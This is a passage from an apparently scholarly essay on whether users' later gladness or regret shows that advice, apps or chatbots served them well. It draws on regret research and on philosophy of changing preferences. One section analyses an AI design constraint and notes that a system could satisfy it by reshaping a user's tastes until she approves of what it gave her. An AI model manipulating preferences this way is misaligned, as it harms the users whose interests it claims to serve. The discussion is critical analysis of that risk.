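Wilson and Gilbert, in *Affective Forecasting*, explain that people may recover sooner from a serious blow than from a minor one because they have more reason to make sense of it. An insult from a close friend, for example, can stop hurting sooner than one from a stranger. In a survey, a user might therefore report less regret over following advice that damaged her marriage than over a wasted evening. Wilson and Gilbert also note that people tend to credit someone else for their own resilience. An employee transferred somewhere he didn't want to go may be surprised at how happy he is there and thank God for it. A user who has made the best of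 a poor recommendation may likewise thank the app.

People don't rationalise trivial setbacks. Gilbert and colleagues point out that nobody needs an elaborate excuse for failing to win a prize for the best-tied shoes. A late night on a feed may often be too minor to prompt much rationalising. Later contentment is therefore probably weaker evidence of benefit when a chatbot has advised someone on a divorce than when a feed has kept her up until midnight.

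### Regret expected and regret felt

Most people expect to feel worse about missing a train by a minute than by half an hour. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues (2004) tested whether they do. Students in a contest each made two rankings of household products by price and bet on one. Some then learned that the ranking they had rejected was correct, so they had nearly won. Others learned that both were wrong. Students who only predicted their feelings expected much more regret over nearly winning than over clearly losing, but those who had nearly won felt no more regret than those who had clearly lost. Subway riders likewise overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel over a near miss. The researchers conclude that people who pay to avoid future regret may be buying emotional insurance they don't need.

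A student who nearly won would have had the T-shirt if she had bet on her other ranking, while a student who clearly lost would have lost either way. Only the first student was worse off because of her choice. Later verdicts may seem more accurate because both groups had lost the same T-shirt, but if both felt the same regret, it was no longer evidence of whose choice had done harm.

Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, suspected that the result depended on details of the contest. The losers had received a sticker worth about a dollar, so they could tell themselves they had won something, and they had waited three minutes before reporting their regret. Fernandez-Duque and Landers ran a similar contest for $10 with no consolation prize and asked the losers about their regret immediately. Participants marked their regret on a 225-millimetre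 line.

| Average regret (mm) | Imagined | Felt |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly won | 104 | 145 |
| Clearly lost | 69 | 66 |

This time people who nearly won felt more regret than others had imagined, and far more than people who had clearly lost. They were also more cautious in the card game that followed. Each card in that game won a dollar, except one that wiped out all the winnings. After picking the number of cards they had planned, 78% of them turned down one more, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined nearly winning.

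However, Fernandez-Duque and Landers left out 12 of the 30 people who were told they had nearly won, because those 12 didn't believe some part of what the researchers had told them. These sceptics reported much less regret, averaging 95, and including them would lower the group's average from 145 to about 125. Leaving out people who see through an experiment is normal practice. But deciding that the game was rigged could also be a way to feel less regret about losing, so the researchers may have removed some of the people whose defences had worked best.

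The two studies don't have to conflict. Regret may be sharp at first and fade within minutes if people have a way to console themselves. Fernandez-Duque and Landers left open whether regret can fade in as little as three minutes, and recommended further studies with consolation prizes of different sizes and with no prize.

Other comparisons of anticipated and experienced regret are just as mixed. In one study in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* (Sevdalis and Harvey, 2007), people who made reasonably high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. In the other study, students who got better marks than they expected felt less joy than they had predicted and, if anything, slightly more regret. The results may differ because people had a reason to explain away a failed negotiation but not a good mark.

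People seem to regret everyday decisions much less often than they expect to. In *Regulation of Experienced and Anticipated Regret in Daily Decision Making* (2016), Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues had 108 people keep an online diary for eight days. Participants regretted 30% of the decisions they had made, but expected to regret 70% of those they were about to make. Immune neglect could explain this gap, but it could also arise because people who expect to regret a decision may take more care over it, and then have nothing to regret. *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (2025) supports this second explanation. In its first study, participants who thought about possible regret before choosing took fewer risks and were more satisfied with the results.

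People also predict ordinary feelings better than the early research suggested. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and artifact*, argued that part of the apparent error comes from how researchers ask the questions. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 people each evening how they expected to feel the next day. Participants overestimated their positive feelings by only two or three points out of 100. Their forecasts of negative feelings matched what they recalled the next evening (both averaged 29.5) better than what they reported during the day (23.7). The study didn't cover regret, but it makes it seem less likely that people generally fail to foresee their own feelings.

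A low regret score may reflect a small task done just before the rating, rather than benefit or rationalising. In *Reducing the impact bias in judgments of post-decisional affect* (Sevdalis and Harvey, 2009), students described a decision they regretted and then rated their regret. Those who solved some easy anagrams in between gave lower ratings than those who didn't (3.6 out of 5, against 4.3). In a further experiment, students who filled in questionnaires about their mood gave an average of 2.9, compared with 4.1 for those who didn't. The students had hardly any time to come to terms with their decisions before giving these ratings. Sevdalis and Harvey think any small task interferes with the thinking that a rating of regret requires.

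### The print that could be exchanged

A stronger test of whether people's contentment reflects what they have is to give them the same thing and vary only whether they can change their minds. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) ran this test with Harvard students who were learning to develop photographs. Each student took 12 pictures that meant something to them, made large prints of two and gave one up, supposedly for the project to keep in England. Some students learned that the print would be sent away immediately. Others could swap it for the one they had kept within the next few days.

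Two days later, students who couldn't swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the other one, than students who could. The difference remained, but was only marginally significant, in a survey sent nine days after the choice, when the chance to swap had expired. One student asked to swap, and the researchers left her out of the analysis. Students asked to predict their feelings thought the option to swap would make no difference.

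Because these students knew in advance whether their choice was final, those who couldn't change it might have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ruled this out in a second experiment, in which students ranked nine art posters and chose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. After they chose, the experimenter told them whether they could exchange the poster within a month. Fifteen minutes later, students who couldn't exchange their poster had moved it up their ranking by about 0.7 of a place, while the others had hardly moved theirs. When the researchers described the experiment to 89 other students, 66% wanted to be in the group that could exchange, which was less satisfied.

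The experiments were small, with 25 students in the first and 29 in the second, and both main results could easily fail to replicate. But the explanation is plausible. Someone who can still return a small sports car keeps asking herself whether it is too cramped, while someone who can't return it decides that it feels like a space capsule.

If Gilbert and Ebert are right, users can endorse the same recommendation less merely because they can undo it. Suppose a chatbot recommends the same laptop to two groups of shoppers, and only one group can return it. The shoppers in that group have the same laptop and a useful extra right, yet they may be less likely to agree that the laptop was worth it. A team that looked only at their answers would conclude that the chatbot had served them worse. It would be wrong to abolish returns on that basis, because Gilbert and Ebert accept that being able to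 change one's mind is valuable when people know little about their options, and the shoppers in the earlier experiment whom a chatbot had misled about their televisions plainly needed that chance.

A hedonist might object that the students who couldn't change their choice did enjoy their prints more, and that pleasure is a benefit wherever it comes from. That seems right, but the extra pleasure came from the finality of the choice, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the print was a good one.

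### Liking what one has chosen

The poster experiment is a variant of a method that psychologists have used since the 1950s to study post-choice rationalisation, the tendency to like something more because one chose it. People rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically they rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower.

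M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that, because ratings are imprecise, people would rate a chosen item higher relative to the rejected one after choosing even if the choice changed nothing. Suppose a woman slightly prefers a Monet to a Van Gogh but happens to give both a six on Monday. Offered one of them, she takes the Monet. On Tuesday she gives the Monet a seven and the Van Gogh a six. Her choice revealed a preference that Monday's ratings had missed, but the change in ratings makes it look as though choosing the Monet made her like it more. To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rank the items twice before choosing. By the second ranking, the item they would later choose had already risen relative to the other, before the choice could have had any effect.

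This criticism weakens decades of older research, but it doesn't disprove post-choice rationalisation. In 2021 Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments designed to avoid the problem and still found that choosing something made people like it more. The criticism also does little to weaken the comparison of the two poster groups. After the students had chosen, the experimenter decided at random who could exchange their poster, so imprecise rankings should have affected both groups equally.

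Companies can easily make the mistake that Chen and Risen describe. If people rate two subscription plans, pick one, and rate it higher a month later, the company may believe that they have come to like the plan more. But some of them will have liked it just as much at the start and only rated it more accurately the second time.

### Judging by how things turned out

Rationalising makes people more inclined to approve of what happened. Hindsight bias and outcome bias can make a later judgement more or less favourable, depending on what the person has learned since.

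The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 with a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Readers of the account who didn't know how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had learned that the British won put it at 57%. Readers who were told that the Gurkhas had won, or that neither side had, also gave higher estimates for the outcome they were told. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, but it still influenced their answers. Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated that experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found the same bias.

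When an evening goes badly, hindsight bias can increase regret, because a person who thinks she should have seen it coming has more to blame herself for. But she might decide that it was bound to happen, and feel better. Wilson and Gilbert describe this as a normal part of recovery. Once people have explained an event to themselves, it seems more inevitable than it was and upsets them less. So hindsight bias can also serve as a defence, and we can't tell from the answer to "do you regret it?" alone which effect it has had.

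Outcome bias is easier to predict. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge a doctor's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if they read that the man had survived and −0.05 if they read that he had died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both cases. Feldman's group replicated this in 2023 with 692 people. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't affect how we judge decisions let the outcome affect their own judgement.

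Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether to take a job at a young company, and both get the same careful answer. One company thrives and the other closes within a year. The first user will probably endorse the advice and the second regret it. Liang and colleagues simulated what happens next before asking for a rating, but this doesn't remove the effect of luck, since one simulated outcome can be as lucky or unlucky as a real one.

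Collecting many verdicts on the same advice helps because good and bad luck partly even out. They don't even out completely if the company merely counts regrets, since a sound choice can disappoint most people who make it, as the sister's bet showed. Collecting more verdicts doesn't reduce rationalising, which shifts nearly everyone's verdict in the same direction. A company can reduce that problem by comparing two versions of a product instead of trusting either score alone, provided that users can explain away a bad result equally easily in both. The comparison isn't fair if, for example, only one version has an undo button.

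## Whether people would have approved of the other path as well

Suppose a chatbot persuades a woman to take a job in Leeds instead of one in Bristol. Five years later she is married to a man she met there, and she says the advice was excellent. Her life in Leeds is good, and she hasn't forgotten anything or explained away a bad result. But if she had gone to Bristol, she would probably have come to love other people and been just as glad she went. In that case, her gladness is not evidence that Leeds was the better choice.

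### A mother at fourteen

Philosophers often discuss this problem using a case from Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*. A 14-year-old girl chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Parfit thinks waiting would have been better, and probably better for her too. Yet he doesn't call her irrational if, all things considered, she has no regrets. She loves her son, who would never have existed if she had waited.

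Could the girl use her future love as a reason to conceive now? People often reason in a similar way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of staying in to work on a paper instead of going to a film, because she knows she will be glad of it the next day. Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. If I make this choice, I will later be glad I did, and my gladness will be reasonable and not based on misleading evidence.
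2. If I can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be no worse informed and no worse a judge of what matters, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Harman rejects step 2, which leaves steps 3 and 4 unsupported. Step 1 is true of the girl, who will love her son and reasonably prefer that he exists, even if she knows that her life would have gone better if she had waited. But before she conceives, she has no son to love, so she doesn't yet have the love that will make that preference reasonable.

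Step 2 is tempting because a similar principle about beliefs is plausible. If I know that tomorrow I will have better evidence and will believe something because of it, I should arguably believe it today. According to Harman, preferences are different because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, while what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, which changes.

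A quicker objection to the girl's reasoning is that it tells her both to conceive now and to wait, because if she waits and has a child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too. Harman agrees that this shows there is a mistake somewhere, but not that it explains what the mistake is. Harman thinks the girl can plainly go wrong, but someone might conclude that she can't, because she will be glad either way.

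People also shouldn't choose whatever they will be gladdest about. Harman imagines a woman who can barely support her four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the fifth child, she will love it and be intensely glad she had it, whereas she would be only mildly glad to have been prudent. A company that compared its products by how strongly people endorsed them could make the same mistake. Users might easily endorse a companion chatbot they had grown attached to more strongly than one that had helped them with their taxes, regardless of which did them more good.

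Harman's objection differs from the familiar worry about adaptive preferences, which people form because their options are limited, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Some philosophers think that deaf people who are glad to be deaf are making the fox's mistake. Harman thinks their gladness is entirely reasonable, because deafness has shaped who they are, but she doesn't think it shows that parents should leave a baby's deafness uncured. She assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many deaf people dispute, but her objection to step 2 doesn't depend on this assumption.

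An adaptive preference isn't always a mistake either. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. If an experience has changed someone deeply, what she has adapted to want may now be better for her than what she used to want. So once a user's tastes have adapted to an app, the app may suit her even if she would have been better off never starting to use it.

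### What people can't regret

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace explains why such attachments spread to the past. Wallace (2016), *Précis of The View from Here*, a summary of his 2013 book, describes "all-in regret" as a preference that something had gone differently, strong enough that one would change it if one could. Affirmation is the opposite preference. If the young mother affirms her son's existence, she is committed to affirming her decision to conceive him, because he wouldn't exist without it. This doesn't justify the decision, which was wrong when she made it, but she can no longer regret it.

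The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a simpler example in *The View from Here*, his review of Wallace's book in the London Review of Books. A friend breaks his promise to drive you to the airport, you miss your flight, and the plane crashes. You can't wish that he had kept his promise, but he still shouldn't have broken it. In the same way, the woman in Leeds can say that she wouldn't change anything and also that the chatbot's advice was careless. A survey whose only question is whether she would choose the same again won't record the second judgement.

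People can be glad that something happened without being glad of what led to it. Wallace points out that a father can celebrate the firefighter who saved his children and still deeply regret having caused the fire. He is glad of the rescue only because there was a fire, and would much prefer that neither had happened. A user who is grateful to a chatbot for calming her down may likewise wish it hadn't alarmed her.

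People can also be torn about a past choice. Wallace discusses a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandoned his family and produced great work in the South Seas. The painter can't fully regret leaving, because his work depended on it, or fully affirm it, because his family still has a complaint against him. If a late-night habit has brought a man close friends online but badly hurt his wife, there may be no single honest answer to whether it was worth it.

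Wallace takes the idea much further. He thinks that if your ancestors met in a refugee camp, your attachment to your own life may commit you to affirming the war that put them there. Nagel finds this extravagant and proposes a limit on how far back affirmation extends. The argument about later verdicts doesn't depend on Wallace's stronger claim, because people are usually surveyed about recent choices that are obviously connected to what they now value.

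### Asking people on both paths

Researchers rarely get to question people on both sides of a life-changing choice. The Turnaway Study, led by Diana Greene Foster at the University of California, San Francisco, did so by recruiting women at 30 American abortion clinics between 2008 and 2010. Some had an abortion, while the clinics turned others away because their pregnancies were slightly past the time limit. The researchers then interviewed the women every six months for five years.

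Few women ended up wishing for the other outcome, whether they had had an abortion or been turned away. At each interview, about 95% or more of those who had had an abortion said it had been the right decision for them. Among those turned away, about 65% still wished a week later that they could have had one, but that share fell to about 12% after the birth and 4% after five years.

The two groups' answers can't settle which path was better, though someone who had interviewed only one group might have taken its answers as proof that its path was. Harman's argument would lead us to expect such answers from women who had come to love a child, and the psychological immune system could produce much the same result. The two questions also weren't exact opposites, since a woman may stop wishing that she had had an abortion without thinking that the refusal was good for her.

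Only 37.5% of the eligible women the researchers approached agreed to take part, and about two-fifths of those who gave a first interview dropped out by the end. Critics such as David Reardon argue that the women most troubled by an abortion were the most likely to refuse or drop out, which would make approval look more common than it was. Approval could also be overstated among the women who were turned away, if the unhappiest of them stopped answering. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but widespread regret in both groups could be hidden only if the unhappiest women were considerably more likely to refuse or drop out.

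The same check would help with smaller choices. Most people who left Facebook for a month said it had been good for them. To tell from their answers whether leaving was better than staying, we would also want to know how many of those who kept their accounts were glad they had.

### Advice from vampires

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that we can learn about the other path by asking people who took it when the choice involves what she calls a transformative experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and changes what they care about most. Falling in love for the first time can do both.

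In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is fabulous. In a passage from her 2014 book, quoted in The Marginalian (2017), she warns against relying on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires. They may be honest and right about how good life is for them, but you are asking whether to become someone who thinks as they do.

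Most evenings on a feed aren't transformative, so Paul's warning has little bearing on whether our viewer should have put her phone down at twenty to eleven. It matters more for someone deciding whether to make a chatbot her closest companion. She might read hundreds of delighted reviews by people who have done so and learn only that they are pleased to have a companion they have come to want.

### How good each life is for the person living it

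If people's preferences depend on which path they take, we need some way of comparing the paths that doesn't simply take one side. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can either teach at Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. One set of numbers that fits the case, with positive numbers for lives he favours and negative ones for lives he dislikes, is:

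| | How he feels about the Oxford life | How he feels about the Swedish life |
|---|---|---|
| If he goes to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If he goes to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

Whichever life he leads, he will say, if asked, that he would not rather have had the other. Bykvist proposes that we ignore how he feels about the life he isn't leading and compare the two numbers on the diagonal, which show how he feels about each life while leading it. The fiddler loves his life (8) and the Oxford philosopher is indifferent to his (0), so the fiddler's life in Sweden is better for him.

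Bykvist also describes a bachelor who will wish he had chosen differently whether or not he marries. Suppose he would dislike his life if he married (−2), and if he stayed single he would like his life (6) but think he would have liked being married even more (8). On Bykvist's view he is better off single, so his regret about not marrying would be mistaken.

It is hard to compare how strongly two possible versions of a person feel. Bykvist answers that we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. His view also seems to favour any drug that makes people love whatever they have. He partly avoids this problem by counting only attitudes that are rational, autonomous and the person's own, but someone then has to decide which attitudes qualify. That is especially hard when a product helped to form them.

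In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) agrees that how you would feel about the life you didn't lead is irrelevant, and gives the example of two dessert menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and you get the ice cream. The first menu is clearly better, but only the diner who chose it will wish for the other dessert. A restaurant that asked customers whether they would rather have had the other dessert would therefore conclude that it should serve the second menu.

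Unlike Bykvist, whose simple model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, Pettigrew also gives weight to the person who is choosing now. He compares a person to a company whose members are her past, present and future selves, with her present self as the chief executive. She should choose the option with the highest weighted average of the values that these selves would give it. With just a present and a future self, that is

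U(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a)

Here u₁(a) is how much she values option a now, u₂(a) is how much she will value it if she chooses it, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights.

Pettigrew's character Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She knows that police work would make her value conformity more, and that the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation would suit her as she is now. Suppose she now rates the police at 3 and conservation at 7, and would later rate the police at 8 if she joined them, or conservation at 7 if she chose that. If her present and future ratings get equal weight, the police average 5.5 and conservation averages 7, so she should choose conservation. Pettigrew would also give less weight to a future self whose values are further from her present ones, which strengthens the case for conservation.

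The same method can be applied to the young mother's case. She would be about equally happy with either child once she had him, but at fourteen she has good reason to prefer waiting, so the method favors waiting. Pettigrew therefore reaches Harman's conclusion by different reasoning. His method also gives a reason to record what users want before they open an app, because it counts the user's earlier plan to watch for ten minutes as well as her later gladness that she stayed for ninety.

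### When later gladness still counts

A defender of later verdicts can reply that most choices aren't like having a child. If Harman stays in to work on her paper, she won't fall in love with anyone or become a different person. She will be glad because staying in was better, which is also why she should do it. Harman accepts this reply. She holds that expecting to be glad is normally a good reason to make a choice, but that some things can defeat it, including misleading evidence, love for someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

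Pettigrew is stricter. In his version of the case, he is choosing between a run and a film, and he thinks "I'll be glad I ran" proves nothing unless he also knows how much he wants to run now and how much he would value the evening if he watched the film instead. In practice the two philosophers may mostly agree. If someone's values stay the same, they would judge the two evenings by the same standard whether they ran or watched the film, so their verdict after one is a fair guide to what they would have said after the other.

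The defender can also rely on cases where the earlier and later selves agree. If our viewer had planned to spend an hour learning to mend a tap, did so, and was glad the next day, her approval can't come only from an attachment the evening created. She could still have been wrong both times, or might have planned and enjoyed something else even more, so agreement isn't proof. But it answers Harman's objection, and a company can check for it by asking some people both before they start and afterwards.

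### Judging a life by its final preferences

Kanwal and Tran want to build later approval into the design of AI systems. In Kanwal and Tran's model, a person's preferences at time t, written θₜ, are part of the situation that a system acts on and can change. The system tries to improve her well-being, subject to several constraints. One of these, reflective endorsement, is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened to her up to the final time T, θ_T is her preferences at T, and D is how dissatisfied she is at T. D is high if she would judge that some readily available change to τ would have been better. ε is the most dissatisfaction the constraint allows.

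A system can meet this constraint by giving a user a life she will approve of, or by changing her preferences until she approves of the life it gave her. Suppose that a year of heavy use would leave her with a dissatisfaction of 5, that the limit is 3, and that each extra point of taste for short videos reduces her dissatisfaction by one. The system could then meet the limit by showing her better videos or by raising her taste for short ones by two points, and the constraint alone gives it no reason to choose the better videos.

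Kanwal and Tran recognize that systems can shape what people want, and they add a constraint called bounded influence to limit this. It compares her expected preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. The difference must stay below a cap at every moment, and its running total must stay within a budget. They describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written, it limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline. Limiting the distance is more useful here, because a cap below two points would stop the system from passing by changing her taste.

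How well this works depends on choices Kanwal and Tran leave open. If the baseline is an ordinary feed that would have changed her taste just as much, the measured influence is zero. If preferences are recorded as numbers, the constraint compares averages, so a system equally likely to push her in either of two opposite directions could also seem to have no influence. A cap tight enough to prevent all manipulation would also prevent much of what people hope to gain from education. Kanwal and Tran say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences involve addiction or violence.

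Their other constraints help less. Epistemic integrity forbids a system to make a person's factual errors worse, which would rule out the kind of approval seen in the Claude conversations where users kept false beliefs without regret. But a person can acquire a taste for short videos without believing anything false. Inner coherence limits conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values, but a system could reduce that conflict by weakening the values. The last constraint, empowerment, requires a system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. If the system had made her tastes simple and predictable, it would be less unsure, so this constraint would limit it less.

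Even a system that never manipulated anyone would face Harman's problem. The woman in Leeds passes the test of reflective endorsement, and the woman in Bristol would pass it too. On its own, the test would also favour the wrong one of Pettigrew's two menus, because only the diner who loves her sorbet would prefer a change.

Kanwal and Tran discuss a much stricter rule by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences being considered. They object that the rule would often recommend doing nothing. A compromise would be to require that the person approve by both her initial and her final preferences. That would rule out a feed that trains a viewer to like what she had hoped to avoid, but also a tutor who gives a bored teenager a love of Russian novels that he had no wish to acquire.

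## How the answer changes with the time of asking

Kanwal and Tran's test depends on what a person thinks at a final time T, which somebody has to choose. A company makes the same choice when it decides whether to survey users ten minutes after a session or a year later. Waiting gives people more information, but what they regret and how they feel about it also change over time, so waiting as long as possible isn't necessarily best.

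### Things done and things left undone

In 1994 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) describes one of the original studies, in which 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, said whether they more regretted their most regrettable action or their most regrettable inaction, both for the past week and for their whole lives. They were almost evenly divided over the past week, but 27 of the 32 regretted the inaction more when they considered their whole lives.

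Gilovich and Medvec offered several explanations for why regret over action fades more than regret over inaction. People do more to repair a bad action, and they work harder to come to terms with it if they can't repair it. When they failed to act, they romanticise what would have happened if they had, and the worries that stopped them come to seem less compelling, so they grow more confident that they could have done it.

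These explanations have different implications for anyone using regret as evidence. If a man apologises for an insult and saves the friendship, the harm shrinks along with his regret. But another man may still regret never having moved abroad only because he has forgotten how poor and frightened he was at twenty.

Later studies have found a weaker pattern. At an exhibit in a Chicago psychology museum, Richardson and Gilovich had 2,600 visitors write down an action and an inaction they regretted and indicate which they regretted more. Each visitor considered either the last few days or their whole life.

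| | Regretted the action more | Regretted the inaction more |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca, past week | 53% | 47% |
| Ithaca, whole life | 16% | 84% |
| Chicago, last few days | 58% | 42% |
| Chicago, whole life | 51% | 49% |

In both cities, regrets of action were less prominent when people looked back over a longer period, but in Chicago regrets of inaction never outnumbered them. Richardson and Gilovich suggest this was because many of the visitors were children, who had not lived long enough to build up regrets of inaction.

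Yeung and Feldman (2022), in *Revisiting the Temporal Pattern of Regret in Action Versus Inaction*, repeated four of the original studies online. Three showed the pattern again, but the Ithaca study did not. Yeung's thesis on the project, *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction* (2021), reports that with 988 participants, the effects that did replicate were about half their original size. It suggests that the mixed results may be due to the word "action", which meant doing something in the Ithaca study but changing something in two of the others.

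These studies also counted which regret people picked, which is different from how strongly they felt it. Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, asked 500 New Zealanders to describe the greatest regret of their lives and rate its intensity from 1 to 9. An inaction was the greatest regret for 54% of them, but people who described an action gave higher ratings (6.27, against 5.71). That difference almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for other features of the decisions, such as whether the decision had broken the person's own rules. The regrets were 22 years old on average, and their age had almost no relation to their intensity.

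There is fairly good evidence that people asked about the long run more often mention regretting things they didn't do, but poor evidence that these regrets hurt more. The difference in frequency affects the answers a company gets when it asks open questions. The morning after her late night, the viewer says "I wish I hadn't watched". A year later she may say "I wish I had taken that evening course", and she may be talking about the same evenings. If the company counts only regrets that mention the app, it will conclude that she no longer regrets those evenings.

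### Hot regret and wistful regret

Daniel Kahneman objected in 1995 that long-term regrets of inaction are mostly wistful and don't trouble people much, unlike hot regret, the wish to kick oneself. He then ran three studies with Gilovich and Medvec. *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) reports that regretted actions mainly brought hot emotions such as anger, while regretted inactions brought both wistful feelings, such as nostalgia, and despairing ones, such as misery. Kahneman was therefore right that some regrets of inaction are wistful, but others do trouble people, as Gilovich and Medvec had argued.

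In *Hot as hell! The self-conscious nature of action regrets*, Kedia and Hilton (2011) repeated parts of this work in France and Germany to find out which hot emotions were involved. People consistently felt more guilt, shame, embarrassment, remorse and anger at themselves over things they had done than over things they hadn't, but not consistently more disgust or anger at others. In most of the studies, they felt more frustration over things they hadn't done. In one study of 149 students, guilt averaged 5.1 out of 7 for actions and 4.0 for inactions, but ratings of regret itself were almost identical, at 5.0 and 5.1.

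A five on a regret scale can mean "I am ashamed of myself" or "I sometimes think about what I missed". A survey the next morning will probably collect more of the first kind of answer, and one ten years later more of the second. The average score could be the same both times even if the kind of regret had changed.

### Cake, fruit salad and the fading of guilt

*Repenting Hyperopia* (Keinan and Kivetz, 2006) argues that people who give in to temptation often regret it the next day but not years later. This partly contradicts the assumption, made by most theories of self-control, that they will be sorry later. The paper uses "hyperopia", the medical word for long-sightedness, to mean the habit of being too prudent for one's own good.

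They asked 124 students to imagine two people, one who had chosen chocolate cake for dessert and one who had chosen fruit salad. Some students were told that this had happened the day before, others a year ago, and others five years ago. The students rated which person now felt greater regret, from 1 (the cake eater) to 7 (the salad eater). The average rating was 4.0 after a day, 4.6 after a year and 5.3 after five years. The cake eater's guilt was rated 3.8 out of 7 after a day but only 1.8 after five years, while ratings of the salad eater's sense of missing out stayed about the same.

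Two smaller groups of train travellers gave similar answers about other choices. The 48 people who read about a cheap cruise and a luxurious one thought the passenger who chose the cheap cruise would have relatively more regret if the trip was 20 years ago (5.1) than if it was yesterday (4.0). For a choice between working and going to a celebration, which 44 people judged, the scores were 5.1 for 20 years ago and 3.3 for yesterday.

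Choosing a fruit salad probably doesn't cause regret five years later. The scale measured only which of two people felt more regret, so a score of 5.3 is possible even if neither felt much. The participants were also guessing about strangers. Keinan and Kivetz therefore asked 63 people in an airport and a park about their own choices between work and pleasure. They randomly assigned each person a kind of choice to recall, from either last week or at least five years ago.

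| Average rating (1 to 7) | Last week | At least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work: regret | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose work: sense of missing out | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Chose pleasure: regret | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Chose pleasure: guilt | 3.4 | 1.7 |

Another survey covered 69 students a week after the winter break. Those who thought about the break that had just ended agreed more that they should have studied, worked and saved, while those who thought about the previous year's break agreed more that they should have travelled, spent money and enjoyed themselves. At a reunion, 24 alumni recalling their winter breaks from 40 years earlier leaned even further towards wishing they had had more fun.

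Keinan and Kivetz explain this by two feelings that change at different rates. Guilt over a pleasure comes from breaking everyday rules, such as work before play, and it fades with time. The sense of missing out persists, and can grow as people notice how many pleasures they have put off and that some won't be available again. Suppose a woman would feel guilt of 8 out of 10 if she went to a party instead of working, and this guilt would halve every month. If she worked instead, her sense of missing out would stay at 4. After two weeks the guilt would be 5.7, so the party would seem the worse choice. After three months it would be 1, so working would seem worse. Her judgment would reverse after one month, even though she had learned nothing new about either choice.

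The evidence that guilt fades is stronger than the evidence that the feeling of missing out grows. The feeling of missing out rose clearly in the airport and park study, but not in any of the three imagined stories. In a later paper, *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) add that in another of their tests the reversal was weaker when they led people to think about the choice coolly instead of emotionally. This is the result we would expect if a passing emotion causes the reversal.

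The difference between actions and inactions can't easily explain these results, because eating cake and eating salad are both actions, and not studying and not travelling are both inactions. But every comparison is between different people, and some also compare recent choices with old ones. A traveller asked to recall an occasion five years ago when she chose work will probably remember missing her cousin's wedding rather than an ordinary Tuesday, while someone asked about last week will describe a night at the office because nothing more memorable happened. Regret would then be higher for the older choices even if nobody's regret had ever grown. The alumni results have a different problem, because people who attend a reunion after 40 years may be those whose hard work paid off, which makes it easier for them to wish they had done less of it.

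### Shoppers who looked ten years ahead

Imagining a longer delay can also change people's answer, and then their behaviour. Keinan and Kivetz asked train travellers which dessert they would regret more. Only 27% named the fruit salad when they imagined looking back the next day, but 78% did when they imagined doing so in five years. When the question gave no date, the figure was 24%, so people seem to think of the near future by default.

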